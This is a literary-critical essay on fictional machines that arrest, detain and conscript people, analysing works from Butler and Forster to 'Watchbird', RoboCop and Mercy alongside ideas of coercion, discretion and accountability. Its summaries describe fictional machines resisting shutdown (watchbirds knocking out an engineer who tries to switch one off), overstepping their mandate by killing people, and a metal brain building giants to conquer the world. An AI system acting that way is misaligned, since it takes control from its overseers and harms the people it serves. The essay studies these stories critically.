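# Fictional machines that arrest, detain and conscript people, and the fears they express

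## Machines that arrest, detain and draft people: definitions and early stories

Machines with power over people's bodies are an old subject of science fiction. In novels, films, comics and games, they catch people, lock them up, put them on trial, or send them to an army or a job they did not choose. Some are robot police officers, and others are whole cities or governments run by computer. One of the earliest stories to develop the idea in detail is "The Machine Stops", which the English novelist E. M. Forster published in November 1909. Critics, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about which fear these stories express, and some of the writers present rule by machine as something to hope for.

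### Coercive authority and its three acts

All these machines have coercive authority, which is the recognised or effective power to make a person do or undergo something by force or the threat of it. The law recognises a police officer's power, whereas a kidnapper's is merely effective, as is that of many fictional machines. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, similarly defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces an older tradition from Thomas Aquinas onwards, in which the state's enforcement of law is among the clearest cases. J. R. Lucas, a later writer in that tradition, tested for force by imagining a thoroughly stubborn man. If something happens to the man whatever he does to prevent it, someone is using force.

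It is less clear whether all government rests on this. John Rawls held that political power is always coercive, but Christopher Morris's *State Coercion and Force* (2011) denies that states are coercive by definition. This matters for fiction because a machine that everybody obeyed gladly would hardly ever need to seize anyone, and Forster's Machine comes close to that.

Automated authority is coercive authority in which a machine makes the decision, carries it out, or does both. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses a similar phrase more broadly, for any automated system through which some people substantially determine what others may know, what they may have and what their options are, such as search engines and social media feeds. Automated authority in the narrower sense ultimately depends on force or a believable threat of it.

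Arrest means seizing someone. The United Nations General Assembly's *Body of Principles for the Protection of All Persons* (1988) defines it as apprehending a person for an alleged offence "or by the action of an authority", and the quoted phrase covers stories in which nobody has committed an offence. Detention means holding someone. The same document excludes people serving a sentence, whom it calls imprisoned, but that distinction depends on a conviction, which few fictional machines require, so a broader usage suits them better. Teaching material from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) groups police custody, prison, house arrest and involuntary hospitalisation together as deprivation of liberty. Conscription is compulsory assignment to military service or, in a wider sense, to any other task that an authority sets.

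Conscription differs from arrest and detention because it requires the victim to act. Aquinas, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, distinguished between a man whom others drag along and a man who acts out of fear, and thought that only the dragged man acts involuntarily. A machine can arrest someone by dragging him and detain him by locking a door. But a conscript has to march or dig with his own limbs, so a machine that drafts people must frighten them, persuade them, or have raised them to serve.

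### Who selects, who decides, who applies force

An ordinary traffic stop illustrates the other terms. A driver is doing 40 in a 30 zone. Somebody has to pick that car out of the traffic, decide what should happen to the driver, and make the car stop. One police officer often does all three within a few minutes, but they are separate jobs, and a machine can do any of them. A camera can select the car, a program can decide on the fine, and a remote switch can cut the engine. Lazar describes something similar to the switch, a smart contract (an agreement that executes itself) that disables a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment.

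The same division runs through all three acts:

| | A machine selects the person | A machine decides the case | A machine applies the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrest** | A camera matches a face to a list of wanted people | A program rules that the match justifies an arrest | A robot seizes the person |
| **Detention** | A program ranks people by the risk they pose | A program settles who stays in and for how long | Automatic doors and guards keep the person inside |
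| **Conscription** | A computer draws names from a register | A program rules on pleas for exemption | An armed machine hunts those who fail to appear |

Discretion is an official's freedom not to apply a rule, or to apply it leniently, in a particular case. The officer at the roadside has discretion if she can wave the driver on after learning that he is taking a sick child to hospital. Automation tends to remove this freedom. Lazar observes that automating a penalty makes it more probable, and that a more probable penalty affects people's choices just as a harsher one does.

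Suppose the officer's sergeant orders her to stop every car from a certain neighbourhood, and she won't do it. This is refusal, which means that an official, soldier or citizen declines to carry out or obey an order. Using discretion is part of her job, but she may lose her job for refusing an order. A driver who won't pull over is also refusing, and he risks the consequences.

If the driver thinks the fine is wrong, he needs accountability, which means that someone must explain the decision, be able to reverse it, and answer for it. He can ask a human officer for her reasons, contest the fine in court, and complain to her superiors. Lazar's account of legitimate power includes the same demands. He holds that good results are never enough, because the right people must also hold the power and use it through procedures that let the people affected understand and contest decisions, with review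 and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct.

A system has a human in the loop when its decisions take effect only after a person approves them. For example, a camera may photograph a car, but the fine goes out only after a clerk has looked at the picture and agreed. How much this protects people depends on how carefully the clerk judges each case, and a clerk who approves a picture every two seconds is judging very little.

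Two special cases are common in fiction: pre-emptive arrest and protective detention. A pre-emptive arrest is an arrest for an offence that has been predicted but not committed. The police would be making one if they seized our driver on Monday because a forecast had him speeding on Friday. Protective detention is confinement that the authority justifies by the safety or good of the person it confines, such as keeping our driver in a cell overnight because he is drunk and might come to harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal theorist Hans Kelsen counted protective custody as a coercive act like any other. John Stuart Mill thought that a man's own good never justified compelling him.

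### Butler's museum and Gernsback's automaton

Fear of machines as masters is older than any story in which a machine makes an arrest. In June 1863 Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) summarises his argument that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, that people were building their own successors, and that humans would one day be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. Butler added that the machines would probably treat people well, at least while they needed them for food and repairs.

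The letter was the seed of a satirical novel, as Butler, in *Erewhon*, recalled in a later preface. By 1872, when the novel appeared, his tone had darkened. The people of Erewhon, a country hidden behind mountains, have destroyed their advanced machines for fear that the machines would outgrow them and make them slaves. They keep the wreckage in a museum. The arrest in the book therefore runs the opposite way from those in later fiction, because people jail a man for carrying a machine. In the Project Gutenberg text the local magistrate finds a watch in the narrator's pocket, marches him to the museum to compare it with the broken watches there, and has him shut up in the town prison. His language teacher tells him that owning a watch is a very grave offence, almost as bad as having typhus. (Illness is a crime in Erewhon, and two sick men whom the magistrate saw that same day are doing hard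 labour on the other side of the wall.)

The magistrate is also an early and fairly unflattering picture of discretion. Human judgement in *Erewhon* is both merciful and biased, often in the same person. The magistrate softens when he sees that the narrator broke the law without knowing it, but the narrator suspects that his own apparent lack of fear and his light hair, which Erewhonians prize, counted for more. Later the narrator catches a cold, and the jailer's daughter, who ought to report him, brings him hot spirits and extra blankets.

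Taylor and Dorin found that machine takeover was the most prominent theme in the writing they surveyed from the 1860s to the 1950s. They were looking for machines that reproduce and evolve, so their sample leans towards that theme. Still, the danger Butler describes is slow and general, and no machine comes to anyone's door.

In May 1924 Hugo Gernsback, an American publisher of technical magazines who later founded the first science fiction magazine, described a "Radio Police Automaton" in *Science and Invention*, as a proposal rather than a story. He insisted that anyone could build it with the means of the day, and pointed to a warship that the United States Navy had recently steered by radio. The automaton was to have a petrol engine, gyroscopes to keep it upright, caterpillar tracks on its feet, a tank of tear gas, a loudspeaker for shouting orders, and spinning discs for hands, with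 lead balls on flexible leads to serve as clubs. It could not make an arrest, because it had no hands to hold anyone with. Bullets would not affect it. Gernsback thought it valuable for dispersing mobs, for war and "even for industrial purposes". The Washington Examiner's *1924 science buffs thought we should manufacture robot police* (2015) offered the passage to fans of *RoboCop*, the film about a cyborg policeman, but the resemblance is loose because Gernsback's machine makes no decisions. Officers in a control car follow a regiment of automata, watch the crowd, choose the targets and steer the machines, which only supply the force.

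### "The Machine Stops"

Fifteen years before that design, Forster (1909) had gone much further in *The Machine Stops*. Taylor and Dorin note that he acknowledged a debt to Butler, and he imagined the world that the Erewhonians smashed their engines to avoid. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide system called the Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation at the press of a button. A Central Committee serves as a human government of sorts and publishes the Book of the Machine. Vashti, a lecturer on music, is content with this life, but her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, is not.

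Kuno wants to stand on the surface. The law allows this with a respirator and an Egression-permit, but he gets only the respirator and climbs an old ventilation shaft he has found. At the top he jumps for the handle of a sealed stopper, and the escaping air blows him out into a grassy hollow in Wessex. He spends the day there, breathing air that leaks from the shaft. Towards sunset the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, closes the hole and the leak stops. Long white worms then come out of the shaft. One winds itself round his leg until he falls, and the worms drag him underground. He wakes in his own room, where friends are asking through the speaking-tubes whether he has had any new ideas.

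It is hard to tell who selected Kuno. Vashti assumes that he walked to an official exit and that someone there reported him to the Central Committee, but Kuno answers, "By no means." The Apparatus came to mend a leak and stripped the hollow of everything movable, including him. On that reading, nobody selected him, and his arrest was a by-product of maintenance. But when a woman who lived on the surface ran to help the screaming Kuno, a worm killed her by piercing her throat, while Kuno was brought home alive to the correct room. The Apparatus may be able to tell an inhabitant from an outsider, or the difference may have been luck.

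Only the Machine uses force. Kuno fights, stamps and cries for help, but none of this affects the worm. Butler's magistrate cannot understand his prisoner's words either, but he can hear an apology in the man's tone of voice.

People decide the punishment afterwards. The Committee threatens Kuno with Homelessness, which means expulsion into the outer air and, as everyone believes, death. His offence is odd, because Vashti has just told him that visiting the surface is "perfectly legal". She is shocked, as the Committee evidently was, by what he describes as having "found out a way of my own". The Committee never carries out the threat within the story, and Kuno would have welcomed it, because he has learned that people are living in the mist and the ferns. For him the rescue is the cruel part, though Vashti calls the Machine "most merciful" for bringing him back.

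The story also includes detention and conscription, though much more quietly. For most of the story no one is holding Vashti, who can open her door whenever she likes and is allowed to travel. Some years after Kuno's escapade, the authorities abolish respirators, so nobody can lawfully reach the surface and the whole population is shut in without any arrests. Conscription appears on the air-ship, where Vashti's fellow passengers are mostly young men whom the public nurseries have sent to fill the rooms of the dead. Another man is returning from Sumatra, where he was assigned to father children. The Committee has refused Kuno's own request to be a father because he is not a type that the Machine wishes to continue. Only Vashti is travelling by choice, but none of the other passengers objects or has to be fetched by a worm.

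Lazar offers a rough test for real systems that can help decide whether the Machine itself is in charge or is a tool of the Committee. Something very likely holds power over a person if it can substantially affect that person, could have acted otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. The Machine easily meets the first condition. It meets the third almost as easily, since the narrator of Forster's story remarks that nobody alive understands the whole Machine and that the Central Committee announces changes it did not cause. The second condition is much harder to settle, because the Machine may only be following the directions its builders left. Lazar would usually trace the power of such a rule-following system back to the people who set it up, but here those people are long dead, so Kuno has no one to argue with.

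Forster's story can support quite different accounts of what people fear in such machines, and critics, lawyers and researchers disagree about which is right. A scheme of four hopes and four fears already exists for stories about intelligent machines in general, but the fears proposed for machines that arrest, detain and conscript are more specific. One is bureaucracy, in which no office will take responsibility for an arrest or order, or correct it, much as Vashti's complaints about faulty music must go through the committee she is complaining about. Another is enforcement without human judgement, since the worms take a man exactly as they take brushwood. Kuno himself fears that people have become material, the "blood corpuscles" in the Machine's arteries, and this fear best fits machines that conscript. A fourth is machine rule, in which a machine governs people, possibly with great kindness,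 and they can no longer overrule it. The opposing hope is that a machine with no favourites would police people more fairly than a magistrate who is lenient towards people with light hair.

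## Fear of bureaucracy: arrests that nobody can correct

Many readers think the machine in these stories represents a real kind of bureaucracy, such as a tax office, a police ministry or a company's billing department. Such a body can make a mistake about a person and use force because of it, and the person may never find anyone who can correct the mistake.

The fear is older than computers. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* (1925), warders arrest a bank official called Josef K. in his lodgings one morning. Nobody ever tells him the charge, and about a year later two men take him to a quarry and kill him. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is one model for thinking about AI, and *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) proposes Kafka's court as an alternative. In the *Frankenstein* model, control is a struggle over who dominates whom, while in Kafka's, people have more and more choices but less and less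 influence over what anything means. The paper is about programs that generate text, but the contrast also suits stories of arrest. K. can hire lawyers, visit offices and draft petitions, but none of it visibly affects his case.

### The machine as a stand-in

The American writer Ted Chiang has made the broadest claim of this kind. Klein (2022), in *Ted Chiang*, asked him what lay behind the worry that superintelligent machines would kill everyone. Chiang answered that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism", as are most fears of technology. He suggested imagining a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new technology and could judge it on its merits, whereas people now expect companies to use it to cut costs by laying them off.

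Chiang's examples are mostly about lost jobs, which are closer to the subject of Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* than to arrest. A generous welfare state would not by itself help a man the police have mistaken for someone else. Chiang's argument also depends on his view of the machines. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* covers both the interview and an article in which he attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion, where programs endlessly design better versions of themselves. Someone who finds that idea implausible needs an explanation for people's fear other than the machines themselves, but someone who takes it seriously does not.

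Isabella Hermann, who writes about AI in science fiction, interprets individual films as stories about people. In *Ex Machina*, an inventor keeps a humanlike female robot locked up while a young programmer tests her. *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (Hermann, 2020) discusses it as a film about suppression and deception in a male-dominated setting. On that reading, the robot is a metaphor for people whom others imprison and deceive. How such films are read has practical consequences, because they are among the narratives about AI that influence research agendas, public acceptance and political decisions. *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (Hermann, 2024) describes how archetypes from popular culture shape the general view of AI, in a debate where Stephen Hawking warned of the end of the human race.

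Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that literal readings of fiction do damage. She reads Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* as a story about a corporation that goes on selling a fairy tale while the sea floods the cities. She also cites the critic Seo-Young Chu's definition of science fiction as "counterfigurative literalization", which roughly means turning figures of speech into literal things. Forster, for example, turned the old complaint of being a cog in a machine into a story about an actual machine.

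For Hermann the robot represents people, whereas Chiang's machine can be a real machine, and he is concerned with who owns it and what they want from it. Chiang told Klein that speculative stories lie on a scale from metaphorical to literal. Kafka's tale of a man who turns into an insect is almost pure metaphor, Kim Stanley Robinson's novels about Mars are simply about Mars, and most stories are somewhere between. The best-known story about a computer error that leads to an arrest is much closer to Robinson's novels, because its computers are the kind that were sending out bills when it was published.

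### From a book club to a death sentence

That story is Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue", published in *Analog* magazine in September 1965. It is told through letters, notices and official messages. Walter A. Child of Panduk, Michigan, belongs to a book club in Chicago, which bills him $4.98 for Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* on a punch card, a stiff card with holes that a computer can read. He posts a cheque before he opens the parcel. In a passage that *Computer makes mistake over a late library book* (2018) reproduces, he explains that he then found the book "missing half its pages", sent it back, and asked for a new copy or a refund. The club has instead sent him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*.

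He returns that too, but the bills continue. His account now wrongly shows a debt for a book he no longer has. Anyone at the club could correct it by reading his letters, but the notices go out automatically and nobody reads his last reply.

The club passes the account to a collection agency, and the debt rises to $6.83, then $7.51, then $10.01. Child explains the whole history to the agency, which could have checked it with the club but doesn't believe him and threatens to sue. Chiang's account fits this stage of the story best, because an agency that makes its money by collecting debts has little reason to want to find that one of them isn't real.

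A small-claims court in Illinois then gives judgment for $15.66, and a court in Michigan duplicates the judgment the next day. Either court could have asked for the letters, but the creditor's claim looks routine to the first court, and the Illinois judgment looks routine to the second.

So far Child has lost less than sixteen dollars. The disaster begins when the amount and the statute number are swapped on the punch card for the judgment, so that $15.66 becomes Statute 1566, under the criminal law. No such statute exists, so the number is changed to the nearest one that does, 1567, which is kidnapping. Earlier corrections in the story all ran into trouble, but this one goes through easily. A clerk who checked the original judgment would have found a dispute over a book.

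The other details on the card, the surname Child and the novel's title and author, are now misread as a crime. The Panduk police write to Chicago about an A. Walter and the "kidnap of child named Robert Louis Stevenson". An officer who had read *Treasure Island* might have recognized the name and stopped the case, but the message does not mention books. It also describes the man as already convicted, so the police have only to find him. Child travels to Chicago to settle the matter in person, and they arrest him at the club's offices.

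The judge does notice that there is no trial transcript, and he asks for more information, in particular whether the victim was harmed. The answer is that Stevenson died at the age of 44. This is true, but it leaves out the year, 1894. Whoever supplied the answer could have ended the case by adding the year, but the judge had not asked for it. A human being then makes things worse by embellishing the answer in a personal reply to the judge, saying that the victim was slain, perhaps by a gang.

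Child's lawyer believes him, but without a transcript the judge has only the computerised record to go on, and he sentences Child to death for first-degree murder. Because all the records are on computer, the state has cut the time for lodging an appeal to five days, with ten more for the court to act on it. Child asks the governor for a pardon instead, but the governor is out of the country. The prison warden offers to let Child escape, and he refuses because he is sure the pardon will come. The governor does issue it, but an error over a routing number holds it up until Child is dead. *Dystopian visions*, a guide for computing teachers from ICT in Education, attributes the ending to an out-of-office reply. The governor's absence delayed the pardon, but the routing error that led to Child's death came after the governor, who had full power to save him, had decided to do so.

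By then several people know the truth or could easily work it out, but none of them manages to correct the error. The lawyer can explain the mistake but has no power to reverse it. The governor can reverse it but can't get the paper to the prison in time. Nobody has to answer for the result, since each office has dealt with the document it received and sent another one on. Accountability would require a person or office able to do all of these things, and Dickson's story has none. The warden is the only official who tries to refuse, but Child turns him down because, even after months of trouble with official procedures, he trusts one more of them.

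### Thurber's publisher

Dickson plainly borrowed from James Thurber, including the unwanted books and the exasperated letters. Thurber (1957) reprinted "File and Forget" in *Alarms and Diversions*. It is a comic exchange of letters, dated from November 1948 to January 1949, with an invented publishing house that believes Thurber has ordered thirty-six copies of a book called *Grandma Was a Nudist*. People make all the errors in the story, which has no computer, and most of them are charming about their mistakes.

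Thurber's first complaint causes the next mistake. To show how badly publishers keep addresses, he jokes that it would not surprise him if they wrote to his mother at 568 Oak Street, Columbus, Ohio, where he lived when he was thirteen. Two weeks later the books arrive there, and the present occupant's small son builds a house out of them. A Miss Gaines in the stock department concludes that Thurber must have wanted thirty-six copies of his own book, and orders those for him too. Thurber then writes to the one man he still knows at the firm and says three times that he wants no more copies, but that man left in 1947 and a Mr. Jordan opens the letter. Based on his twenty years in publishing and his understanding of "the creative spirit", Jordan decides that the author is going through a passing depression and sends the books.

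Human discretion does not help here. Jordan looks past the literal words to the person behind them, as a sympathetic official should, and so reads a flat refusal as a request. A human reader alone might not have saved Child, because someone like Jordan could have misread his letters too.

Thurber's troubles stay small, however. Seventy-two books reach West Cornwall, and he sets fire to them on a public highway. A state policeman rescues most of them and traces the owner through a note Jordan had left in one. The publisher cannot fine him or send anyone to fetch him. Dickson's story keeps the books and the letters but connects the mail-order department to the courts.

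### A false rebel and a misprinted name

In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), a programmer uses the weakness of official records against the state. Ascher (1962) summarised the plot in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computer stories for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. A computer helps to keep a totalitarian government in power, and the chief programmer gradually alters the data in its memory. He brings about a revolution by blaming revolutionary acts on Sam Hall, a nonexistent man named after the hero of an English folk song.

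In both Dickson's and Anderson's stories, the authorities act on a false record simply because it is on file. This leads to an innocent man's death in Dickson's story and helps to bring down a tyranny in Anderson's. Anderson adds that someone may falsify a record deliberately. Anyone who can change the computer's memory has some of the government's power, even if his official job is only to maintain that memory. Ascher therefore grouped the story with others about people's responsibility for how they use computers.

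Small versions of the programmer's trick are common. ICT in Education's guide describes a booking system that would not accept its author's credit as payment for a course, so a senior administrator changed the price of the course. When a shop's scanner could not read a barcode, the cashier scanned a different product and altered the price. Both women got the right result by entering false information. Nobody in Dickson's story has both the access and the nerve to do the same for Child.

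In Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985), an official swats an insect, which falls into a printer and makes it misprint a name on an arrest warrant. The warrant was meant for Tuttle, a heating engineer who does unauthorised repairs, but it names Buttle. Armed police cut through the ceiling of the Buttles' flat at Christmas, put Mr. Buttle in a restraining bag, and ask his wife to sign a receipt for him. He dies under interrogation. His upstairs neighbour, Jill Layton, saw the arrest and tries to report the mistake. The ministry's clerks send her from desk to desk for the proper stamp, and the authorities come to regard her as a suspect.

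Buttle's ministry is worried about the bookkeeping, because it charges people for their own interrogation and has charged the wrong account. Sam Lowry, a clerk, takes a refund cheque to Buttle's widow, who asks what the ministry has done with the body. Later his friend Jack Lint, the interrogator, says he made no mistake, because another department delivered the wrong man to him as the right one and he accepted the man in good faith. Lint explains the problem better than any official in Dickson's story does. He could have found the error by listening to Buttle, but his job requires him to disbelieve prisoners.

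### What the computer adds

Thurber's publisher has neither a computer nor police, so comparing it with Dickson's story cannot show which of the two makes the difference. Kafka's court has no computer, but it has plenty of force and kills K. In *Brazil*, people cut the hole in the ceiling, while the machines mostly print things and break down. An arrest that nobody can correct therefore does not depend on a computer. Computers could still make such arrests more frequent, quicker or harder to dispute, and Dickson's plot gives some idea of how.

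Speed matters in the story because it is uneven. Ascher had warned three years earlier that computers would speed up some parts of a culture but not others, and that faster action would force people to decide faster. The judgment against Child is in force in a second state within a day, while his letters, his lawyer's efforts and the governor's pardon move at the old pace. The short time limit on appeals makes this worse, because the state has treated quick retrieval of records as if it were quick discovery of the truth. Still, a slower process would not have helped much while every office was reading the same false card.

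Errors do more harm when records are linked. Thurber's publisher keeps several contradictory files, but he has some protection because no other organisation acts on them. Child's account passes from a shop to a debt collector, then to the courts of two states and the police, and each transfer removes some of the context. Thurber's secretary can enclose copies of all the correspondence, although the man who receives them is in hospital and his colleague has not read them. A punch card has room only for a name, a number and a title, and a title without the word "book" beside it can be taken for a crime. But better links might have saved Child, because a system that matched victims against dates of death would have rejected a charge of kidnapping a man who died in 1894.

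Other writers have most enjoyed adding the belief that the machine cannot be wrong. Thurber's publishers, by contrast, apologise in nearly every letter, though they still send him the books. Ascher describes "Alicia Marches on Washington", a *Saturday Evening Post* story about a woman who tries to return $86.16 that the tax service refunded to her by mistake. She works her way up to the official in charge, who turns out to be a computer because the tax system has become too complicated for any human brain. It tells her, "We do not make mistakes. To err is human." Ascher thought this an unfortunate portrait of a computer. It is silly as engineering, but it portrays an office rather well.

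Dickson's judge is more interesting than either, because he doubts the record. As the human in the loop, he asks a sensible question, but it is answered from the same records, and the answer agrees with them. Ascher argued in 1962 that when a computer gathers and analyses the information and a person makes the decision, the program and the choice of relevant facts have already settled most of it, and the decision is only "a last obvious step". Police who arrested innocent people after facial recognition matches were in a similar position if they checked the match only against the picture that had produced it.

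So the computer does add something, mostly by linking offices. An error in one office becomes evidence in the next, where nobody knows how it began. This supports the bureaucratic reading, although the computer in these stories is a working part of the institution as well as a symbol of it. It supports Chiang's wording less. Profit explains the book club and the collection agency, but the courts, the police and Gilliam's ministry would be just as dangerous in a country with free child care. The reader who asked about the plot in *Computer makes mistake over a late library book* had remembered the book club as a library, and the story was still horrifying without the commercial motive.

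### Machines with aims of their own

Fear of bureaucracy is a poor explanation for stories in which the machine has motives of its own. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", from the 1890s, a chess-playing automaton loses a game and strangles its inventor. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a scientist makes a metal brain conscious, and while he is away it starts building giants three hundred feet high to conquer the world. Neither story involves a clerical error, and a better complaints procedure would not help the victims. Ascher, who describes both stories, judged that such plots were no longer a major theme by 1962, but her survey covered computers and largely left out robots, where a reader would expect to find machines that rebel.

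Some stories that seem to be exceptions also fit the bureaucratic reading. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist", a military computer called Karl solves problems in pure mathematics but answers military ones with insults. Its designer secretly installed a circuit that produces the insults, so the aims are his, even though the machine appears to have opinions.

A defender of the reading can also argue that an institution has aims of its own, which perhaps none of its staff share. A company can pursue profit, or a ministry its own survival, long after everyone in it would rather stop. This is a fair way to read many stories about runaway machines, but applying it to all of them would make the reading impossible to refute, because any goal a writer gave to a machine would count as a company's goal in disguise. Chiang's own scale allows for stories that are literally about what they describe,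 and a reader who thinks that machines might one day have goals can take Hamilton's metal brain literally, silly as it is.

Error is also the wrong explanation when the machine's record is accurate. Child, Buttle and Thurber could prove to anyone who would listen that the record was false. A man seized by a robot for something he really did has no mistake to point to and can only ask for mercy.

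## Fear of enforcement without human judgement: robot police and judges

A human officer might let a guilty man off or refuse an order to arrest his neighbours, but a robot would probably do neither. On this reading, people who fear robot police and machine judges fear losing the human who could make those choices.

Discretion protects individuals from rules that fit their cases badly, while refusal to obey orders protects everybody from whoever gives them. A machine could have either without the other. A robot might be lenient with motorists but round up the opposition when the president told it to, or it might fine people for every trivial parking offence but refuse to fire on a crowd.

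The philosopher Alva Noë argues for discretion in KNKX's *Deconstructing The Philosophies Of 'RoboCop'* (2014). He had seen the remake of *RoboCop* with his colleague Hubert Dreyfus, the author of *What Computers Can't Do*. Noë explains that Dreyfus would have added to the film's case that reasoning power and unlimited information do not make a good judge, because there are no algorithms for hard cases. A good judge has to decide when the rules give no answer. Dreyfus formed his view of computers when programs mostly followed rules written by people.

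### How "Watchbird" stretches the meaning of murder

In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (*Galaxy*, February 1953), seven American manufacturers build flying machines that detect the brain waves and gland activity of a person who is about to kill, and knock him down with an electric shock. The police cut their homicide squad to a few officers. One policeman asks whether anyone will arrest a man stopped by a watchbird, since he hasn't murdered anybody, and his captain admits he doesn't know.

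Some murderers give off no signal, so a simple watchbird would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. The engineers add learning circuits, which let the birds find new signs of murder and pass them to one another. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, objects that machines should not make decisions that belong to people. The government's representative replies that restricting the birds on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the victims. Gelsen has no answer, and for a while he seems to have been wrong, as violent crime falls by half and then by half again.

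The engineers have defined murder for the birds as an act of violence that consists of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of one living organism by another. A lawyer's definition would have been closer to the unlawful killing of a human being, but the engineers' version includes neither "unlawful" nor "human". The birds also have to work out for themselves what counts as a living organism.

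The birds act sensibly at first. One stuns a frightened thief who is about to shoot a grocer. Another kills a hired gunman who feels nothing as he takes aim and so gives off no signal. Then a bird attacks a slaughterhouse worker, because cattle are living organisms and the definition has no exemption for legal trades. The definition also covers maltreatment, so a farmer may not whip his horse. Hunters and fishermen have to stop too. A bird gives an old man with a weak heart a mild shock to stop him from swatting a fly, and he dies.

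Then an engineer tries to switch off a watchbird, and another bird knocks him out. The birds have noticed that they carry on most of the functions of a living thing and that switching them off ends those functions. By the same reasoning a running car can be alive, so a bird stops a tired driver from turning off his engine. A surgeon's first cut breaks a living organism, so a bird drives him away from the table and the patient dies. Finally the birds extend their protection to crops and to the Earth itself, so nobody can plough. People begin to starve, but the birds ignore this because they look only for acts, and letting someone starve is an omission.

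The birds also check their results and find that murder has increased enormously since they started work. It has increased because they keep counting more kinds of acts as murder, but they conclude that stunning people is not working and start to kill them.

The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* attributes the disaster to the birds' ability to learn combined with their complete literal-mindedness. That explanation fits the cattle and the fly, which the definition already covers. But the birds extend it to the car by analogy, much as a human judge extends a precedent to a new case. A judge who concluded that parking is murder would assume she had made a mistake and go back over her reasoning. The birds can't recognise that a conclusion is absurd, and nobody who could is supervising them. Macintyre, Gelsen's chief engineer, thinks he can add a circuit for things that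 look like murder but are not. Gelsen suspects that he and Macintyre would have to know what murder is and why to write the exceptions properly, and that if they knew that, they would not need the birds.

Bad engineering causes some of the damage. The birds have no central control, and the manufacturers can switch them off only one at a time, when they come in for a weekly check. With a remote switch, Gelsen could have ended the trouble at the slaughterhouse. He and his colleagues respond by building the Hawks, faster and better-armoured machines that hunt watchbirds, and in their hurry they again leave out any restricting circuit. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers other kinds of living organism to kill.

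One scene goes against the rest of the story. Guards have strapped a prisoner into the electric chair when a watchbird gets into the room, knocks down the warden as he reaches for the switch, and stands guard over the condemned man. The watchbird makes no exception for the state, just as it makes none for farmers. Readers who oppose the death penalty may well cheer it on, although it understands mercy no more here than it did with the fly.

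### ED-209 and the court in *Mercy*

In Paul Verhoeven's film *RoboCop* (1987), Omni Consumer Products runs the Detroit police under contract. A senior executive, Dick Jones, shows the board a heavy two-legged robot called ED-209 and asks a younger colleague, Kinney, to point a pistol at it. The robot gives Kinney twenty seconds to put the gun down. He drops it at once, but the robot keeps counting and then shoots him dead as technicians try to disconnect it. Jones calls this a glitch. The head of the company says he is very disappointed and soon turns to the subject of interest payments.

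Kinney obeys, but ED-209 fails to register that his pistol is on the floor, which everyone else in the boardroom can see. A robot that applied its own rule correctly would have spared him, so he did not need mercy, although the scene is often taken as a picture of merciless law enforcement. The scene is a better argument for a human in the loop than for discretion, because anyone in that room with the power to forbid the shot would have done so.

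The judge in Timur Bekmambetov's film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, makes much better use of the evidence. Chris Raven, a Los Angeles detective who has championed the city's new AI court, wakes up in the court's chair, charged with murdering his wife. The judge, an AI called Maddox that appears on a screen as a woman, gives him 90 minutes and access to the city's cameras, phones and records. He has to bring the estimated probability of his guilt below 92 per cent, or the chair will kill him.

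The threshold is less extreme than it looks. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt, *p*, is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), which means above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Still, even if Maddox's estimates were accurate, eight of every hundred people it executed at exactly 92 per cent would be innocent.

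The procedure is more alarming than the percentage. Raven has to prove his innocence before a deadline, with no lawyer, jury or time to appeal. An American jury that thinks the law or the penalty is wrong can acquit a man it believes is guilty. Maddox's court cannot do this, and nothing Raven could say about his character or his grief would matter unless it changed the percentage.

Critics disagreed about whether the film warns against such judges or favours them. Its premise suggests a warning, since few viewers would want to sit in that chair. The plot weakens that reading, because Maddox turns out to be reasonable, comes to doubt the evidence, and helps Raven find the real killer. The court did once execute an innocent man, but that was because a police officer had hidden the evidence that would have cleared him. Near the end Raven tells Maddox that humans and AI both make mistakes and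 learn from them.

The critics who think that the film favours AI judges are more convincing, at least about the second half. But Maddox becomes a good judge only by departing from the court's procedure and paying attention to a man who is guilty according to the figures. Bekmambetov keeps discretion in the court but gives it to the machine. A viewer could come out believing that a judge needs discretion and no longer caring whether the judge is human. Researchers have since tested this preference in experiments with people.

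### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Murder is hard to define, so a defender of automation might start with speeding. Speeding is a strict liability offence, so the driver's intentions do not matter. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics observes that it looks easy to write a program that compares a car's speed with the limit and determines who is liable.

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how programmers would automate the enforcement of speed limits. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper at Stanford Law School in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The researchers used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute, then had 52 programmers, each working alone, write programs that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. Some had instructions to follow the letter of the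 law and others its intent, while a third group worked from a detailed specification that had been through legal review.

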